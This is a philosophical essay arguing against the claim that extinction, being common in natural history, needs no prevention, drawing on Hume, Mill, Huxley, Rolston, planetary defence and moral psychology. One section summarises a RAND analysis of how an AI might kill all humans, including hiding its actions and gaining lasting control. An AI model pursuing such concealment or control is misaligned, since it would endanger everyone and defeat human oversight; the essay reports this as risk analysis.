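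On the usual reading of this passage, purely descriptive premises cannot establish a moral conclusion on their own. Facts still matter to morals. The fact that a mushroom is poisonous is an excellent reason not to serve it to guests, given the further premise that one ought not to poison them. A speaker who moves directly from the five mass extinctions to the moral conclusion makes the leap Hume described. Premise 3 fills this gap because it is itself a claim about what is wrong and what needs prevention. Hume's point does not show that this claim is false, but it does mean that the advocate must support it with more than the facts in premise 1.

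G. E. Moore introduced the term "naturalistic fallacy" in *Principia Ethica* (1903) for an error about definition. He held that goodness is a simple property that nobody can analyse in non-moral terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* names the hedonist Jeremy Bentham among those Moore accused of it. Someone who defines "good" as "pleasant" commits the fallacy as much as someone who defines it as "natural", so it has no special connection with wild nature.

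In *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of that book, G. E. Moore argued that if "healthy" means only normal for an organism, it remains an open question whether health is good. He was willing to agree that it is, but not that the definition proves it, since the excellence of Socrates and Shakespeare was not normal. Similarly, one can understand that extinction is ordinary and still ask whether it is acceptable.

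An advocate of premise 3 commits this fallacy only if they defend the premise by claiming that "acceptable" just means "ordinary in nature", which hardly anyone would do. Philosophers also dispute how much G. E. Moore's open question argument proves. Whether water is H2O was an open question until chemists discovered that it is. A philosopher who identifies goodness with some natural property could say that this, too, is a discovery and not a matter of definition. It is therefore unwise to rest the case against premise 3 on Moore's argument.

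To appeal to nature is to conclude that something is good or permissible because it is natural. Such an argument need not involve a hidden "ought" or a redefined word. Premise 3 is an appeal to nature openly stated as a general rule, so the way to test it is to look for counterexamples.

Mill wrote that nature kills every living being once, often after long torture, and that it starves people, freezes them and crushes them with stones. If the fact that nature does something were a sufficient reason for doing it, people could kill and torture too. Since nobody accepts that, he concluded that we should ask what it is good to do, without using nature as a guide.

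Mill also answered the argument that natural destruction serves a good end, an argument similar to Pyron's claim that extinction is the engine of evolution. He argued that the Great Fire of London, which people believed had made the city healthier, would have had the same effect if arsonists had started it, and the arson would still have been a crime.

### Child mortality, smallpox and death in childbirth

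According to Premise 3, what is ordinary in nature is not wrong and does not need to be prevented. Mill's examples of killing and arson count against the first claim as applied to human actions. Medicine is a clearer test of the second claim than these examples are, because a disease can be worth preventing even if nobody is at fault for it.

Before modern medicine, by common estimates, roughly half of all children died before adulthood. Perhaps one birth in a hundred killed the mother, so a woman who bore six children had about a 6 per cent chance of dying in childbirth. Smallpox killed around three in ten of those who caught it. These deaths were natural in the narrow sense that they came mostly from microbes and human anatomy, not from anyone's decision. They were also far more common than extinction, since the background risk that a given species will die out within a century is tiny.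 If being common made a harm less necessary to prevent, the case for letting children die would have been much stronger than the case for letting a toad species go extinct.

Preventing those deaths was plainly right even when they were common, which is a further difficulty for premise 3. Under the rule, a child's death would need preventing in a country where vaccines and clean water have made such deaths rare, but not in the same country when they were common. Anyone who followed the rule would start to care about a cause of death only after other people had ignored the rule and nearly eliminated that cause.

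Mill saw that the rule would also make ordinary prudence wrong. If natural harms were part of a wise order, he wrote, it would be impious to drain a pestilential marsh, cure a toothache or put up an umbrella. Thomas Henry Huxley, the biologist who did most to defend Darwin in public, similarly wrote in *Evolution and Ethics* that, to be consistent, people who justified the removal of the weak as the way evolution works "must rank medicine among the black arts".

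Smallpox is a more complicated case than the other two. Vaccination ended the spread of the virus, which now exists only in laboratory stocks, and the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Biologists disagree about whether a virus is alive, but if it is, people came close to a deliberate extinction, and hardly anyone thinks they did wrong. This gives the advocate a good reply to anyone who holds that human-caused extinction is always wrong, but it doesn't support premise 3. Eradication was right because the virus killed and disfigured people, and no one defended it by pointing out that viruses have often died out before.

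Restricting premise 3 to species, as Pyron in effect does, would remove the medical counterexamples, but ordinariness cannot justify the restriction, because these human deaths were ordinary too. A more promising way to save the premise is to weaken it to a presumption. Arrangements that have lasted a long time have passed a kind of test, and people who interfere with a system they do not understand often make it worse. A doctor who hesitates before removing an organ with no known function is sensibly following this rule of thumb. But the rule is a reason for caution about changing things, and extinction is a change. A forest with its present insects and birds has lasted for thousands of years, and nobody has tested whether it would last without them, so the weakened premise becomes a moderate argument for conservation.

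### Huxley and the ethics of evolution

Some writers have given evolution more authority than a rule of thumb, suggesting that if natural selection produced human beings and their moral sense, it may also show how they should live. Huxley rejected this in "Evolution and Ethics", his 1893 Romanes Lecture at Oxford. He accepted that moral feelings have evolved, but pointed out that immoral feelings have too, so a thief or a murderer follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. Knowing where both kinds of feeling came from gives nobody a new reason to prefer the moral ones.

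He also objected to the phrase "survival of the fittest", because people hear "fittest" as "best". Fitness depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. If it warmed, the Thames valley might suit only the animals of a tropical jungle. The survivors would be better adapted to the new conditions, but that would not show that the change was an improvement. Likewise, the claim that extinction clears away the poorly adapted does not show that extinction makes things better.

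Huxley concluded that moral progress depends on combating the "cosmic process", his name for the natural course of things, including the struggle for existence. This conclusion surprised his audience. Andrew Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), thought it sounded like a recantation coming from the pioneer of evolution, and noted that Leslie Stephen and Herbert Spencer had both published criticisms.

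If morality itself evolved, it is hard to see how it can be opposed to evolution, as Huxley held. He addressed this in a note to the lecture, conceding that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of the general process of evolution, as the governor that limits a steam engine's speed is part of the engine. Mill's distinction resolves most of the remaining difficulty, because morality can be natural in the broad sense and still often require people to resist what would happen without their intervention.

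John Dewey responded to Huxley's lecture in his own *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), in which he defended a naturalist view of morals. He argued that a gardener who keeps out weeds is using one part of nature to control another, not fighting nature as a whole. Dewey also thought that Huxley had separated the fittest from the ethically best too sharply. The conditions people must adapt to include laws, institutions and other people's expectations, so anyone fit for life in society must be able to cooperate.

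Spencer had gone further than Dewey. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he argued that conduct is better the more evolved it is. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, G. E. Moore found two arguments in Spencer's book. In the first, Spencer shows that certain conduct is more evolved and treats this as proof that it is better, which leaves out the essential step. In the second, he argues more carefully that evolved conduct is better because it tends to produce more life, and life on the whole contains more pleasure than pain. This argument does not jump from "is" to "ought", because Spencer states his moral assumption that a surplus of pleasure makes life good.

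G. E. Moore still found Spencer's argument faulty. He objected that if pleasure is the only good, a small amount of intensely happy life could be worth more than a vast amount barely worth living, so more life is not always better. He may be right, but even if Spencer's whole theory were correct, it would not help the natural-history argument. Spencer judged acts good when they promote life, and he thought that the most evolved conduct avoids mutual injury and favours mutual aid. By these standards, a catastrophe that killed people on a large scale would be about as bad as anything could be. Dewey's view also implies that preventing one would be as natural as weeding a garden.

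Susana Nuccetelli writes in *Moral Knowledge* that evolutionary theorists in ethics now seem able to claim that their challenge depends neither on defining an ethical concept in natural terms nor on inferring what people ought to do from the facts. If they can support this claim, they avoid the objections of Hume and G. E. Moore. Premise 3 would still need separate support, because a theory of how people came to have moral beliefs does not imply that a destructive event is acceptable if it has happened before.

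### What facts about nature can contribute

The best defence of the natural-history argument is to give up premise 3 as a general rule and claim only that natural history can correct some of the factual beliefs on which people's moral views partly rest. Someone might support a conservation programme because they believe that genera are disappearing faster every decade. Wiens and Saban found that they are not, and a reasonable supporter should take that into account. This involves no fallacy, because it corrects a factual premise without changing the person's values.

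Corrections of this kind can help the advocate considerably in particular disputes by making a predicted harm look smaller or less certain, which weakens the reason to prevent it. But to show that there is little reason to prevent human-caused extinctions in general, the corrections would have to bring the expected harm close to zero, and some of them, such as the evidence on the speed of carbon release, suggest greater harm.

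Natural history can also show what is feasible. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so if a species is certain to disappear within a few years whatever people do, the money for saving it is probably better spent elsewhere. G. E. Moore opposed evolutionary ethics but agreed that the theory of evolution can help people discover what they can attain and how. He called this a "humble, ancillary" service. Mill likewise proposed replacing the advice to follow nature, which he thought useless, with the advice to study it. He gave the example of a person crossing a narrow bridge without a parapet, who does well to know the laws of balance.

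Doubts about feasibility can weaken the case for prevention in individual cases, but seldom in general. People can stop hunting, clearing forests and moving predators to islands. If Patrick Moore was right that conservation programmes have already reduced extinctions, then prevention works, and his claim does not support an argument against it. Huxley expected life on Earth to decline eventually and doubted that humans could stop it, but he saw no limit to how far people might improve the conditions of existence over a period longer than recorded history.

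The advocate's strongest point is against the belief in a fixed natural order. Until the late eighteenth century, many European naturalists thought that species could not disappear. They believed that each had a necessary place in a great chain of being, which would break if a link were lost. Fossils showed that species had disappeared. Natural history therefore removes the factual basis for arguing that every species has a permanent place and that people must keep the order as they found it. A weaker form of this belief survives in the idea that a landscape has one correct state, usually the one it was in before some chosen date. Pyron's examples of ice sheets and vanished cats are a fair reply to that idea.

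Refuting one reason for preventing extinction does not supply a reason for allowing it. If a medieval bridge turns out to be a modern copy, there is one less reason to maintain it, but people still need to cross the river. Most reasons for preventing extinctions, such as the usefulness of other species, the suffering of animals and the value of diversity, do not depend on a fixed natural order.

The same evidence counts against another old belief about natural order, that extinction improves the world by removing inferior forms. Early evolutionary thinkers often held this belief, and Pyron's essay contains traces of it. But a frog species that dies out because people drain its pond was poorly adapted only to living without the pond, which doesn't make it inferior in general.

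## Whether it matters that humans are the cause

An advocate of the natural-history argument can support premise 2 by comparing an ice sheet that destroys one species of frog with a logging company that destroys another. The losses are the same size and nobody blames the ice sheet, so it may seem arbitrary to blame the company.

How bad an event is and whether anyone acted wrongly are separate questions. An event is bad if it leaves things worse, whatever caused it, and an act is wrong if the person should not have done it. A flood that drowns a village is bad, but nobody has done wrong unless, say, an engineer ignored a crack in the dam. A poisoner whose victim survives unharmed has done wrong without causing much harm. The cause of an extinction could therefore make no difference to how bad the loss is but a large difference to whether people are permitted to bring it about.

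### Death by natural causes and murder

In *Duties to Endangered Species* (1995), Holmes Rolston, a philosopher at Colorado State University, accepted that species die out all the time in natural history. But he held that natural extinction is as morally distinct from human-caused extinction as death by natural causes is from murder.

Much of Rolston's case concerns what follows an extinction. He describes natural extinction as the loss of a species that no longer fits its habitat, after which related or competing species take its place. Human-caused extinction usually leaves no successors, because people also destroy the conditions in which new species form. "One opens doors, the other closes them," he wrote. He also thought of a species as a lineage that maintains a form of life over thousands or millions of years. When a single Chapman's rhododendron dies in the south-eastern United States,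 another grows in its place, but when the last one dies, the lineage ends. He called killing a whole lineage "superkilling". He also pointed out that humans are the only species with moral agency, and that they can now foresee the effects of their actions and reverse some of them.

He concluded that people have a duty to avoid causing extinctions, though other considerations can override it, as with pests and disease organisms. In his view, people have no duty to save a species from natural extinction, except perhaps for the sake of other people who might want it as a resource or a museum piece.

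The biological part of this contrast is weaker than it looks, because the difference is one of frequency and speed, which is roughly what Rolston's word "typically" allows. Natural extinctions often end a lineage without descendants, and the asteroid that struck at the end of the Cretaceous ended many this way. Rolston reasonably treated such catastrophes as rare anomalies, but they were still natural. Human disturbance also occasionally helps new species begin to form. After settlers planted apple trees in North America, some of the fruit flies that had lived on hawthorn moved to apples, and the two populations have partly separated since.

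The comparison with murder also needs adjusting, because most people who have caused extinctions did not intend to. Negligent killing, as in the case of the locked factory, is a closer parallel. The comparison with natural death is a more serious problem for his argument. "Death by natural causes" includes the childhood deaths that medicine rightly prevents, although the phrase suggests an old man dying in bed. So the comparison supports a duty not to exterminate species, but not his claim that nobody needs to rescue them from nature.

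Many cases involve both human and natural causes. The fungus that has killed frogs on several continents is natural, but the trade in live amphibians helped to spread it. Pyron and Pennell suggest that some lineages were already in decline before global change began, which would also make the human and natural causes hard to separate. Under Rolston's rule, whether anyone has a duty to save a frog species for its own sake depends on how much of its decline is due to each, which biologists often cannot determine.

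None of these objections affects his point about agency, which Safina and May also made.

### What other philosophers make of the cause

Environmental philosophers mostly agree that human-caused extinctions are wrong, with exceptions such as the smallpox virus, but disagree about why. *The ethics of species extinctions*, by Wienhues, Baard and colleagues, reviews their reasons. These fall into two groups, according to whether it matters what caused the extinction.

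Several accounts of why extinction is bad would apply equally if an asteroid caused it. Ronald Sandler holds that some species are valuable because people value them, and admirers of a songbird lose it whether a storm or a bulldozer destroyed its last forest. Joel Feinberg argued that people owe the protection of species to future humans, who would miss a useful plant just as much if a volcano had buried it. Neither account implies that a human cause makes an extinction worse.

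Other accounts apply only when people cause the extinction. John Passmore called the wanton eradication of species vandalism, which only an agent can commit. Anna Wienhues, the review's first author, argues that people owe justice to individual living things and often deprive them unjustly of habitat. She writes that "each anthropogenic extinction is a memorial for past injustices", a description that would not fit an extinction with a purely natural cause.

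A thought experiment Richard Sylvan published in 1973 can help separate the two groups. The last person on Earth goes about destroying every living thing, painlessly if possible. No human will suffer for it, but Sylvan thought it plainly wrong and concluded that an ethics concerned only with humans is incomplete. In a variant, the last person dies peacefully and a comet sterilises the planet the next day. Readers who regret this as much as the first case probably believe that other living things have value of their own, while those who now feel little regret were objecting to the person's conduct.

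Many people will have both reactions, which are compatible. Wienhues and colleagues cite Russell Powell for the view that all extinctions are similarly bad, which makes human causation less important but not irrelevant. On this view, the ice sheet and the logging company can cause equal losses, though only the company did wrong. This seems more defensible than Rolston's position because it does not require natural extinctions to be harmless.

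### Doing harm and allowing it

Philosophers disagree about whether causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one of the same size. Common morality treats it as worse. As Rolston describes this view, people have a strong duty not to harm others and a weaker, though important, duty to help them. For example, a surgeon must not take a kidney from an unwilling patient to save another patient's life, but most people do not think they are obliged to donate a kidney to a stranger.

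The duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help in two respects. Benefits to other people do not easily outweigh it, and it can require greater sacrifices. A driver who can reach an appointment only by running someone over must miss it, however important it is. One reason for the difference is that people can nearly always avoid killing anyone by not acting, whereas an equally strict duty to help would take over a person's whole life, because no one could rescue everybody who needs rescuing.

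James Rachels challenged this distinction in 1975 with two cases. In the first, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath to gain an inheritance. In the second, a man goes into the bathroom intending to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and the man does nothing while he drowns. The second man seems just as bad as the first, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself.

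Defenders of the distinction reasonably reply that both men have the same wicked motive and that the second could have saved the child without any sacrifice, so these features may hide a difference that matters in other cases. The example shows that letting someone die can be as bad as killing, but not that it always is. The dispute does not support the natural-history argument, because neither side thinks that the number of children who drown by accident makes it acceptable to drown one.

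Common morality treats the duty to help people as weaker than the duty not to harm them. Rolston goes well beyond this for species, since he recognises no duty to save a species from natural extinction for the species' own sake. Applying his rule to natural disasters that kill people would mean abandoning the duty to help them, which he himself affirms.

### One asteroid in three situations

Suppose an asteroid hits a city and kills a million people. In one version, it is on its natural course and nobody can do anything about it. In a second, someone has deliberately steered it towards the city. In a third, it is on its natural course, and a government could deflect it at modest cost but does nothing.

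If only outcomes count, the three events are equally bad, since the same million people die in each. But nobody could have brought about a better result when the asteroid was unstoppable, so nobody acted wrongly in that case. The person who steered an asteroid and the government that ignored one could both have prevented the deaths. If doing so would have been equally easy for both, their conduct was equally wrong.

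If agency counts as well, steering the asteroid is the worst thing anyone does in these examples. The government's inaction is also seriously wrong, because it could have saved so many lives with little sacrifice, but it is usually less wrong than an attack. The inaction would be easier to excuse if deflecting the asteroid had required a great sacrifice, such as the lives of the crew. The attacker could not excuse the attack by saying that holding back would have been expensive.

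| The asteroid | If only outcomes count | If agency counts too |
|---|---|---|
| On a natural course, and unstoppable | Terrible, but nobody acts wrongly | The same |
| Steered into the city | Wrong, because a million people die | Wrong, and worse than failing to deflect it |
| On a natural course, and someone fails to deflect it | As wrong as steering it, if equally easy to avoid | Wrong, but usually less so, depending on the cost |

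No one does wrong when an unstoppable asteroid hits Earth. The natural-history argument would need a moral view on which the same is true when someone steers an asteroid into Earth. Neither a view concerned only with outcomes nor one concerned with agency implies this. If only outcomes matter, people have reason to prevent natural catastrophes as well as human-caused ones, which adds to their duties. If agency matters, the human-caused ones are worse. On both views, earlier asteroid impacts are irrelevant because they do not reduce the number of deaths or the attacker's control over the deaths.

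Whether humans cause a catastrophe matters most to the people who would cause it, and less to a rescuer. If two asteroids were approaching two cities of a million people each, one naturally and the other because an enemy had steered it, and the only rocket available could stop just one of them, the residents of both cities would have the same claim on whoever controlled the rocket. There may be a case for stopping the steered asteroid, perhaps to discourage another attack, but the deaths it caused would be no worse for the victims.

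Many of the people who could prevent harm from climate change are also causing it. A government that closes its coal-fired power stations is partly rescuing people from floods and heat, but it is mainly stopping its own contribution to them. Much of climate change prevention therefore falls under the stronger duty not to harm. That duty applies less clearly to individuals, since one household's emissions make only a minute difference, but a large country or an oil company can't easily use that excuse.

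### Planetary defence

Governments already spend money on preventing natural catastrophes. On 26 September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that posed no threat to the Earth, to test whether an impact could change an asteroid's path. The mission, called the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), cost around 325 million dollars.

The craft weighed less than 600 kilograms and struck at about six kilometres a second. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit its companion, and after the impact it took about 33 minutes less. NASA had set the minimum for success at 73 seconds. The debris thrown off by the collision explains much of the difference, since it pushed the asteroid in the opposite direction, as exhaust pushes a rocket. One test on one small asteroid doesn't prove that the method would work on a much larger object, or on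 one discovered only months before it arrived.

DART nevertheless changed the moral position. Until people could find and deflect asteroids, they could not stop any impact. Once they can, a failure to look for asteroids or act on a warning may be somebody's fault. Asteroids are as natural as before, but people now have a responsibility because they have the ability to act.

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Later measurements put its diameter at about 60 metres, large enough to devastate a city. On 18 February 2025, NASA estimated a 3.1 per cent probability that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Further observations reduced the estimate to a few thousandths of a per cent within a week. Impacts of this size are far more common in the Earth's history than mass extinctions. The space agencies still responded by measuring the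 orbit more carefully, which they would have had no reason to do if premise 3 were true.

The case also shows where the two moral views could lead to different decisions. While the orbit was uncertain, the places at risk lay along a band from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. A deflection that was too weak could have moved an impact from one part of this band to another. If it spared a city but destroyed a town, someone who cares only about outcomes would approve, provided that fewer people died. Someone who thinks that agency matters might still approve, but the disaster would now be partly human-caused, so they would have to explain to the town's residents why others had redirected the danger towards them.

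In 1994, Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. Because dangerous impacts are rare, they thought that deliberate misuse might pose a greater risk than the asteroids themselves. The record of past impacts is a fair guide to how often asteroids will hit the Earth naturally, but not to how often people would cause an impact.

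### Whether one species among many can be to blame

In First Things' *Human Beings a Mass Extinction Event! So What?*, Wesley J. Smith, a conservative writer on bioethics, challenged people who deny that humans are special. If humans are just another species, he asked, what difference does it make if they cause a mass extinction but thrive anyway? He anticipated three answers. To the objection that people would upset the balance of nature, he replied that new life would emerge, as it had five times before. To the objection that humans depend on other species, he replied that this makes the effect on humans what matters most. And he said his opponents have no right to appeal to the loss of beauty, because nobody can measure beauty.

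Smith did not want his readers to accept mass extinction. His answer was human exceptionalism, the view that simply being human creates a duty to conserve nature. He challenged readers to name one other creature with a responsibility to set aside its own thriving for other species.

He is right that no other known animal has such a responsibility. But it probably comes from a capacity that most humans have, not from being human. Nobody blames a newborn baby for anything, though it is human. An intelligent alien who understood extinction and exterminated the whales for amusement would be as blameworthy as a human who did the same. Unlike beavers, the alien and adult humans can foresee consequences, consider reasons for and against an act, and change course. This ability can evolve like any other, so humans can be one species among many and still be responsible for what they do.

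Humans can have this responsibility without being worth more than other animals, just as adults are responsible for how they treat small children without being more valuable than the children. Smith's second reply overlooks a similar point, because people who say that extinctions matter when they harm humans are not saying that extinctions matter only then, or that they matter most then.

Advocates of the natural-history argument rely on the same ability. When Pyron urged his readers to stop saving species for their own sake, he assumed that they could weigh his reasons and change their behavior, which beavers cannot do.

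Blame, however, belongs to particular people and depends on what they could have known. The first settlers who brought rats to a remote island could hardly have predicted that its birds would disappear. Their ignorance can excuse them, but the loss of the birds is just as great. Officials who drain the last pond where a rare frog lives, after biologists have warned them, do not have that excuse. Rolston similarly observes that people once had little power to cause extinctions and little knowledge of those they caused inadvertently.

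### Predators and natural extinctions

Some readers will suspect that this reasoning has absurd implications. If natural harms are worth preventing, people might have to stop lions from killing zebras and rescue every species that is dying out naturally. These readers would conclude that there must be some truth in the idea that natural harms need no prevention.

A few philosophers accept part of the supposedly absurd conclusion. Wienhues and colleagues cite Jeff McMahan among those who argue that there are reasons in favour of the extinction of predatory species, because predation causes so much suffering. Other animal and environmental ethicists reject such proposals, some because of the difficulty of carrying them out and others because they object in principle to interfering with nature in this way.

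The practical difficulties are serious. Removing the lions from a savannah, for example, might not spare the zebras a bad death. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, where there were no wolves. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen. Nearly all of them starved the following winter, and in 1966 a biologist counted 42.

There can therefore be a reason to prevent something without there being a reason to prevent it now, or by any means. If someone found a safe way to spare zebras pain without starving them or damaging the savannah, using it would not obviously be wrong. A person who accepts the distinction between doing and allowing harm can add that the duty to help is limited, and that nobody has to spend their life preventing harm on the savannah. Neither answer depends on the rule that natural harms are acceptable.

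Natural extinctions are less of a problem than the objection suggests. At a background rate of 2 extinctions per million species-years, about 14 of the world's 69,000 known vertebrate species would die out naturally in a century. Trying to save them would be demanding, but it would be a small part of existing conservation work. Identifying them among the far larger number that people are endangering would be harder. There may also be little reason to try in some cases. Someone who values only individual animals, for example, need not mind if a species dwindles over thousands of years without any of its members suffering unusually.

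In any case, the objection counts against the natural-history argument. If people had a duty to stop predation and natural extinction, they would have more to prevent than they now suppose. If that duty is too demanding to be credible, the sensible response is to limit how much help people owe, which would leave their duty not to cause harm unchanged.

### How people judge the same harm with different causes

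*Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments testing whether people care about the cause when the harm is the same. In one comparison, shown in a later presentation (Siegrist, 2018), the oil was described as either leaking from an oil platform or seeping naturally from the sea floor. It killed more than 1,200 birds in both versions, yet participants judged the outcome more negatively when people had caused it. Once the researchers allowed for how bad the event made participants feel, the cause had no separate effect on their ratings.

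Brown, Peterson and colleagues (2005), in *The judged seriousness of an environmental loss*, had found the same pattern with a wider set of causes. They asked people to judge losses, such as a herd of elk or a large stand of trees, caused by illegal behaviour, carelessness, economic and population growth, or natural events. People considered losses from illegal behaviour or carelessness the most serious, losses from growth only slightly less serious, and losses from natural events much less serious. The small gap between illegal behaviour and growth is surprising, since building houses for a growing population is usually legal.

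Siegrist and Sütterlin regard the effect as a bias, because equal harms ought to count equally when governments compare costs and benefits. They are right for that purpose, since the loss of 1,200 birds is equally large whatever caused it. But a person who reads about a leaking oil platform may reasonably infer that somebody was careless, that the leak could happen again and that better inspection would prevent it. A natural seep gives no reason to infer any of this. If participants considered these differences when they rated how negative or serious an event was, they were giving a sensible answer to a slightly different question. The role of feelings in the ratings does not show that they were biased, because anger at carelessness can be justified.

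An experiment in which the correct answer is a number gives clearer evidence of bias. In Ames and Fiske's *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), participants read about a town with a water shortage, saw a series of damages flash on a screen, such as $600 for lost crops, and estimated the total. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, the experiment had 55 participants and the true total was $2,862. Those who believed a man had diverted the river on purpose gave an average of $5,120, while the others gave $2,753. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* adds that people still exaggerated when the researchers paid them to be accurate.

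The two reports disagree about what the second group read. Scientific American describes an accidental diversion, and the Association for Psychological Science describes a drought. If it was an accident, the study shows an effect of intention, and people can cause harm without leading others to make the same error. That would limit the study's relevance to human-caused extinction and climate change, which are mostly side effects of other activities. In either case, participants made a mistake in addition, which does not show that they were wrong to condemn the man.

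The experiments show only that people care more about human-caused catastrophes than natural ones. An advocate might conclude that this concern is exaggerated and should fall to the level of concern about natural catastrophes, but people could also close the gap by taking natural harms more seriously. Some evidence suggests that part of the mistake is taking natural harms too lightly. Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011), in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, gave 185 people, mostly American undergraduates, ten pairs of misfortunes and told them that the harm in each pair was equally severe. In every pair, more people preferred the natural version. For burns, 86 chose lightning and 28 the power line, although 127 thought the lightning scarier.

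Not every pair was a perfect match, since one compared a dog bite with a stabbing. When Rudski and colleagues asked 91 other people about responsibility and outrage, the artificial version provoked more outrage in seven of the ten pairs. Some preference for natural harms seemed to remain after they accounted for this difference, but that result is tentative because there were only ten pairs.

Newer work points to a general trust in nature. *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature* (2024) reports that many American adults prefer a natural product to an artificial one even when the two are chemically identical, and sometimes rate natural products above better artificial ones. People who had lived through a natural disaster trusted nature no less than others did. This trust may partly explain the appeal of premise 3, which would be a reason to be suspicious of it.

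A human cause can even make people less willing to help. In *Donating to disaster victims*, Zagefka, Noor and colleagues asked 76 people to read about a flood on a fictitious island. Some read that the storm had been unusually strong, and others that the dams had been poorly built. According to The Psychologist, the second group was far less willing to give money, because people tend to hold the victims of man-made disasters more responsible for their own situation. That judgement is unfair to victims who had no part in building the dams.

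## What a catastrophe would take from people, from the species and from the future

A catastrophe can kill people, end the human species and prevent everything that later generations would have done. The word "extinction" covers all three losses, although each can occur without the others. A nuclear war could cause mass death without ending the species, and if everyone freely chose not to have children, the species would die out in little more than a century without anyone dying early. The natural-history argument is based on the record of lost species, so its advocates still have to show that this record is relevant to the deaths and the lost future.

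### Catastrophes that leave survivors

In the nineteenth century, hunters reduced the American bison from tens of millions of animals to fewer than a thousand. Because some survived, the slaughter adds nothing to an extinction rate measured in extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). A catastrophe that killed nearly everyone on Earth would add nothing to it either. A species can last a million years whether its members mostly die of old age or in massacres, so its typical duration cannot be used to work out how they died or to excuse killing them.

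Many of the catastrophes people fear would leave survivors. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article, Vermeer (2025) describes how he and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked for ways AI could kill every human being. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a conclusive one, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They asked only whether an AI could succeed using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, not whether it would try.

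They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. If an AI only accelerated current climate change, people could still live somewhere, perhaps near the poles.

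They did find two possible routes to extinction. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, though an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of industrial greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Vermeer judges that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed.

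Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would not have to kill everyone at once, because if people had permanently lost control, it could kill the survivors later. This is a good reason not to assume that survivors of a first attack would be safe. The RAND team partly allowed for this by assuming that an AI would have to be able to operate without people to cause extinction, so the two sides seem to disagree mainly about how likely an AI is to gain lasting control.

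The pathogen that spares 800,000 people kills more than eight billion without causing any species to go extinct. Premise 1 is about how ordinary extinction is, so it does not apply here. An advocate could reply that epidemics and wars have always killed people on a large scale. That reply uses no fossil evidence and depends entirely on premise 3, so the same objection from medicine applies to it.

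Extinction could still make a catastrophe worse for the people who die in it. They would know that they were the last of their kind, which other animals presumably do not. People in ordinary disasters can hope that their children, their town or their work will outlast them. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) follows the survivors of a pandemic until only one is left, and much of his misery comes from knowing that nobody will come after him. Such suffering is also a harm to individuals, and the history of other species gives no reason to discount it.

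### Whether a species has value beyond its members

Conservationists often hold that the end of a species is bad in itself, apart from any harm to animals or people. The philosopher Catia Faria rejects this view on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. She argues that extinction does animals no harm beyond their deaths, since the last member of a species loses no more by dying than any of the millions that died before it.

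Faria's main example is the European lion, which lived from the Iberian Peninsula to Greece and the Caucasus. The lions attacked people and ate their livestock, and by her account people had wiped them out in the region by about AD 100. If a species has value that does not depend on its being good for anyone, the lions' extinction made the world worse in one way. If that value outweighs human welfare, people would have a compelling reason to bring lions back to Europe, however much harm the lions did. Hardly anyone would accept that. If it weighs less than human welfare, people still have a reason to regret the extinction, and in some imaginable cases they ought to bring the lions back even though no human or animal would benefit. Faria finds this implausible too, and concludes that species have no such value.

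A reader called Lukas replied in the comments that a reason can exist even if other reasons massively outweigh it. This removes much of the difficulty. A firefighter who carries a child out of a burning museum and leaves a Rembrandt behind has done the right thing, and can still regret the loss of the painting. Faria answered that she and Lukas might have different intuitions. She replaced the lion with a parasite, because many people are fond of large carnivores, and said that she could see no reason at all to save a parasite if people could flourish only without it. Many readers will agree with her, but their disgust may make it hard to notice a small value, and someone who thinks that species have value can also think that some have less than others.

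Lukas also denied that regret implies a duty to reintroduce the lion. Someone who values wild species because they exist more or less independently of people would not regain what they valued if people put lions in a forest. Faria thought he was probably right, but concluded from this that the value of species cannot justify conservation. That does not follow, because most conservation work protects species that still exist.

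In another reply she imagined a government that preserves a native language by killing large numbers of foreign speakers. This would obviously be wrong, and she compared it to killing hybrid wolves to preserve the Iberian wolf. The comparison is a strong objection to some conservation methods, but it does not show that languages or species are worthless. A person can condemn the killings and still think that something is lost when a language dies out.

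Faria's objections therefore do not rule out that species have some value of their own, but they make it hard to believe that this value is large enough to justify serious harm to people or animals. The natural-history argument is strongest here, in the modest version that cites past extinctions hardly anyone regrets. Together with Faria's example, that version gives fairly good support to the view that losing a species, apart from all the effects of the loss, matters less than many conservationists suppose.

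A defender of species can answer with the philosopher G. A. Cohen's argument that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something slightly better. People can look after their town's medieval church without mourning every church that burned down in the Middle Ages. Similarly, they can care about living rhinoceroses and be indifferent to trilobites, the armoured sea animals that died out about 252 million years ago. This answer is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the simple idea that each extinction removes a fixed amount of value from the world, whenever it occurs.

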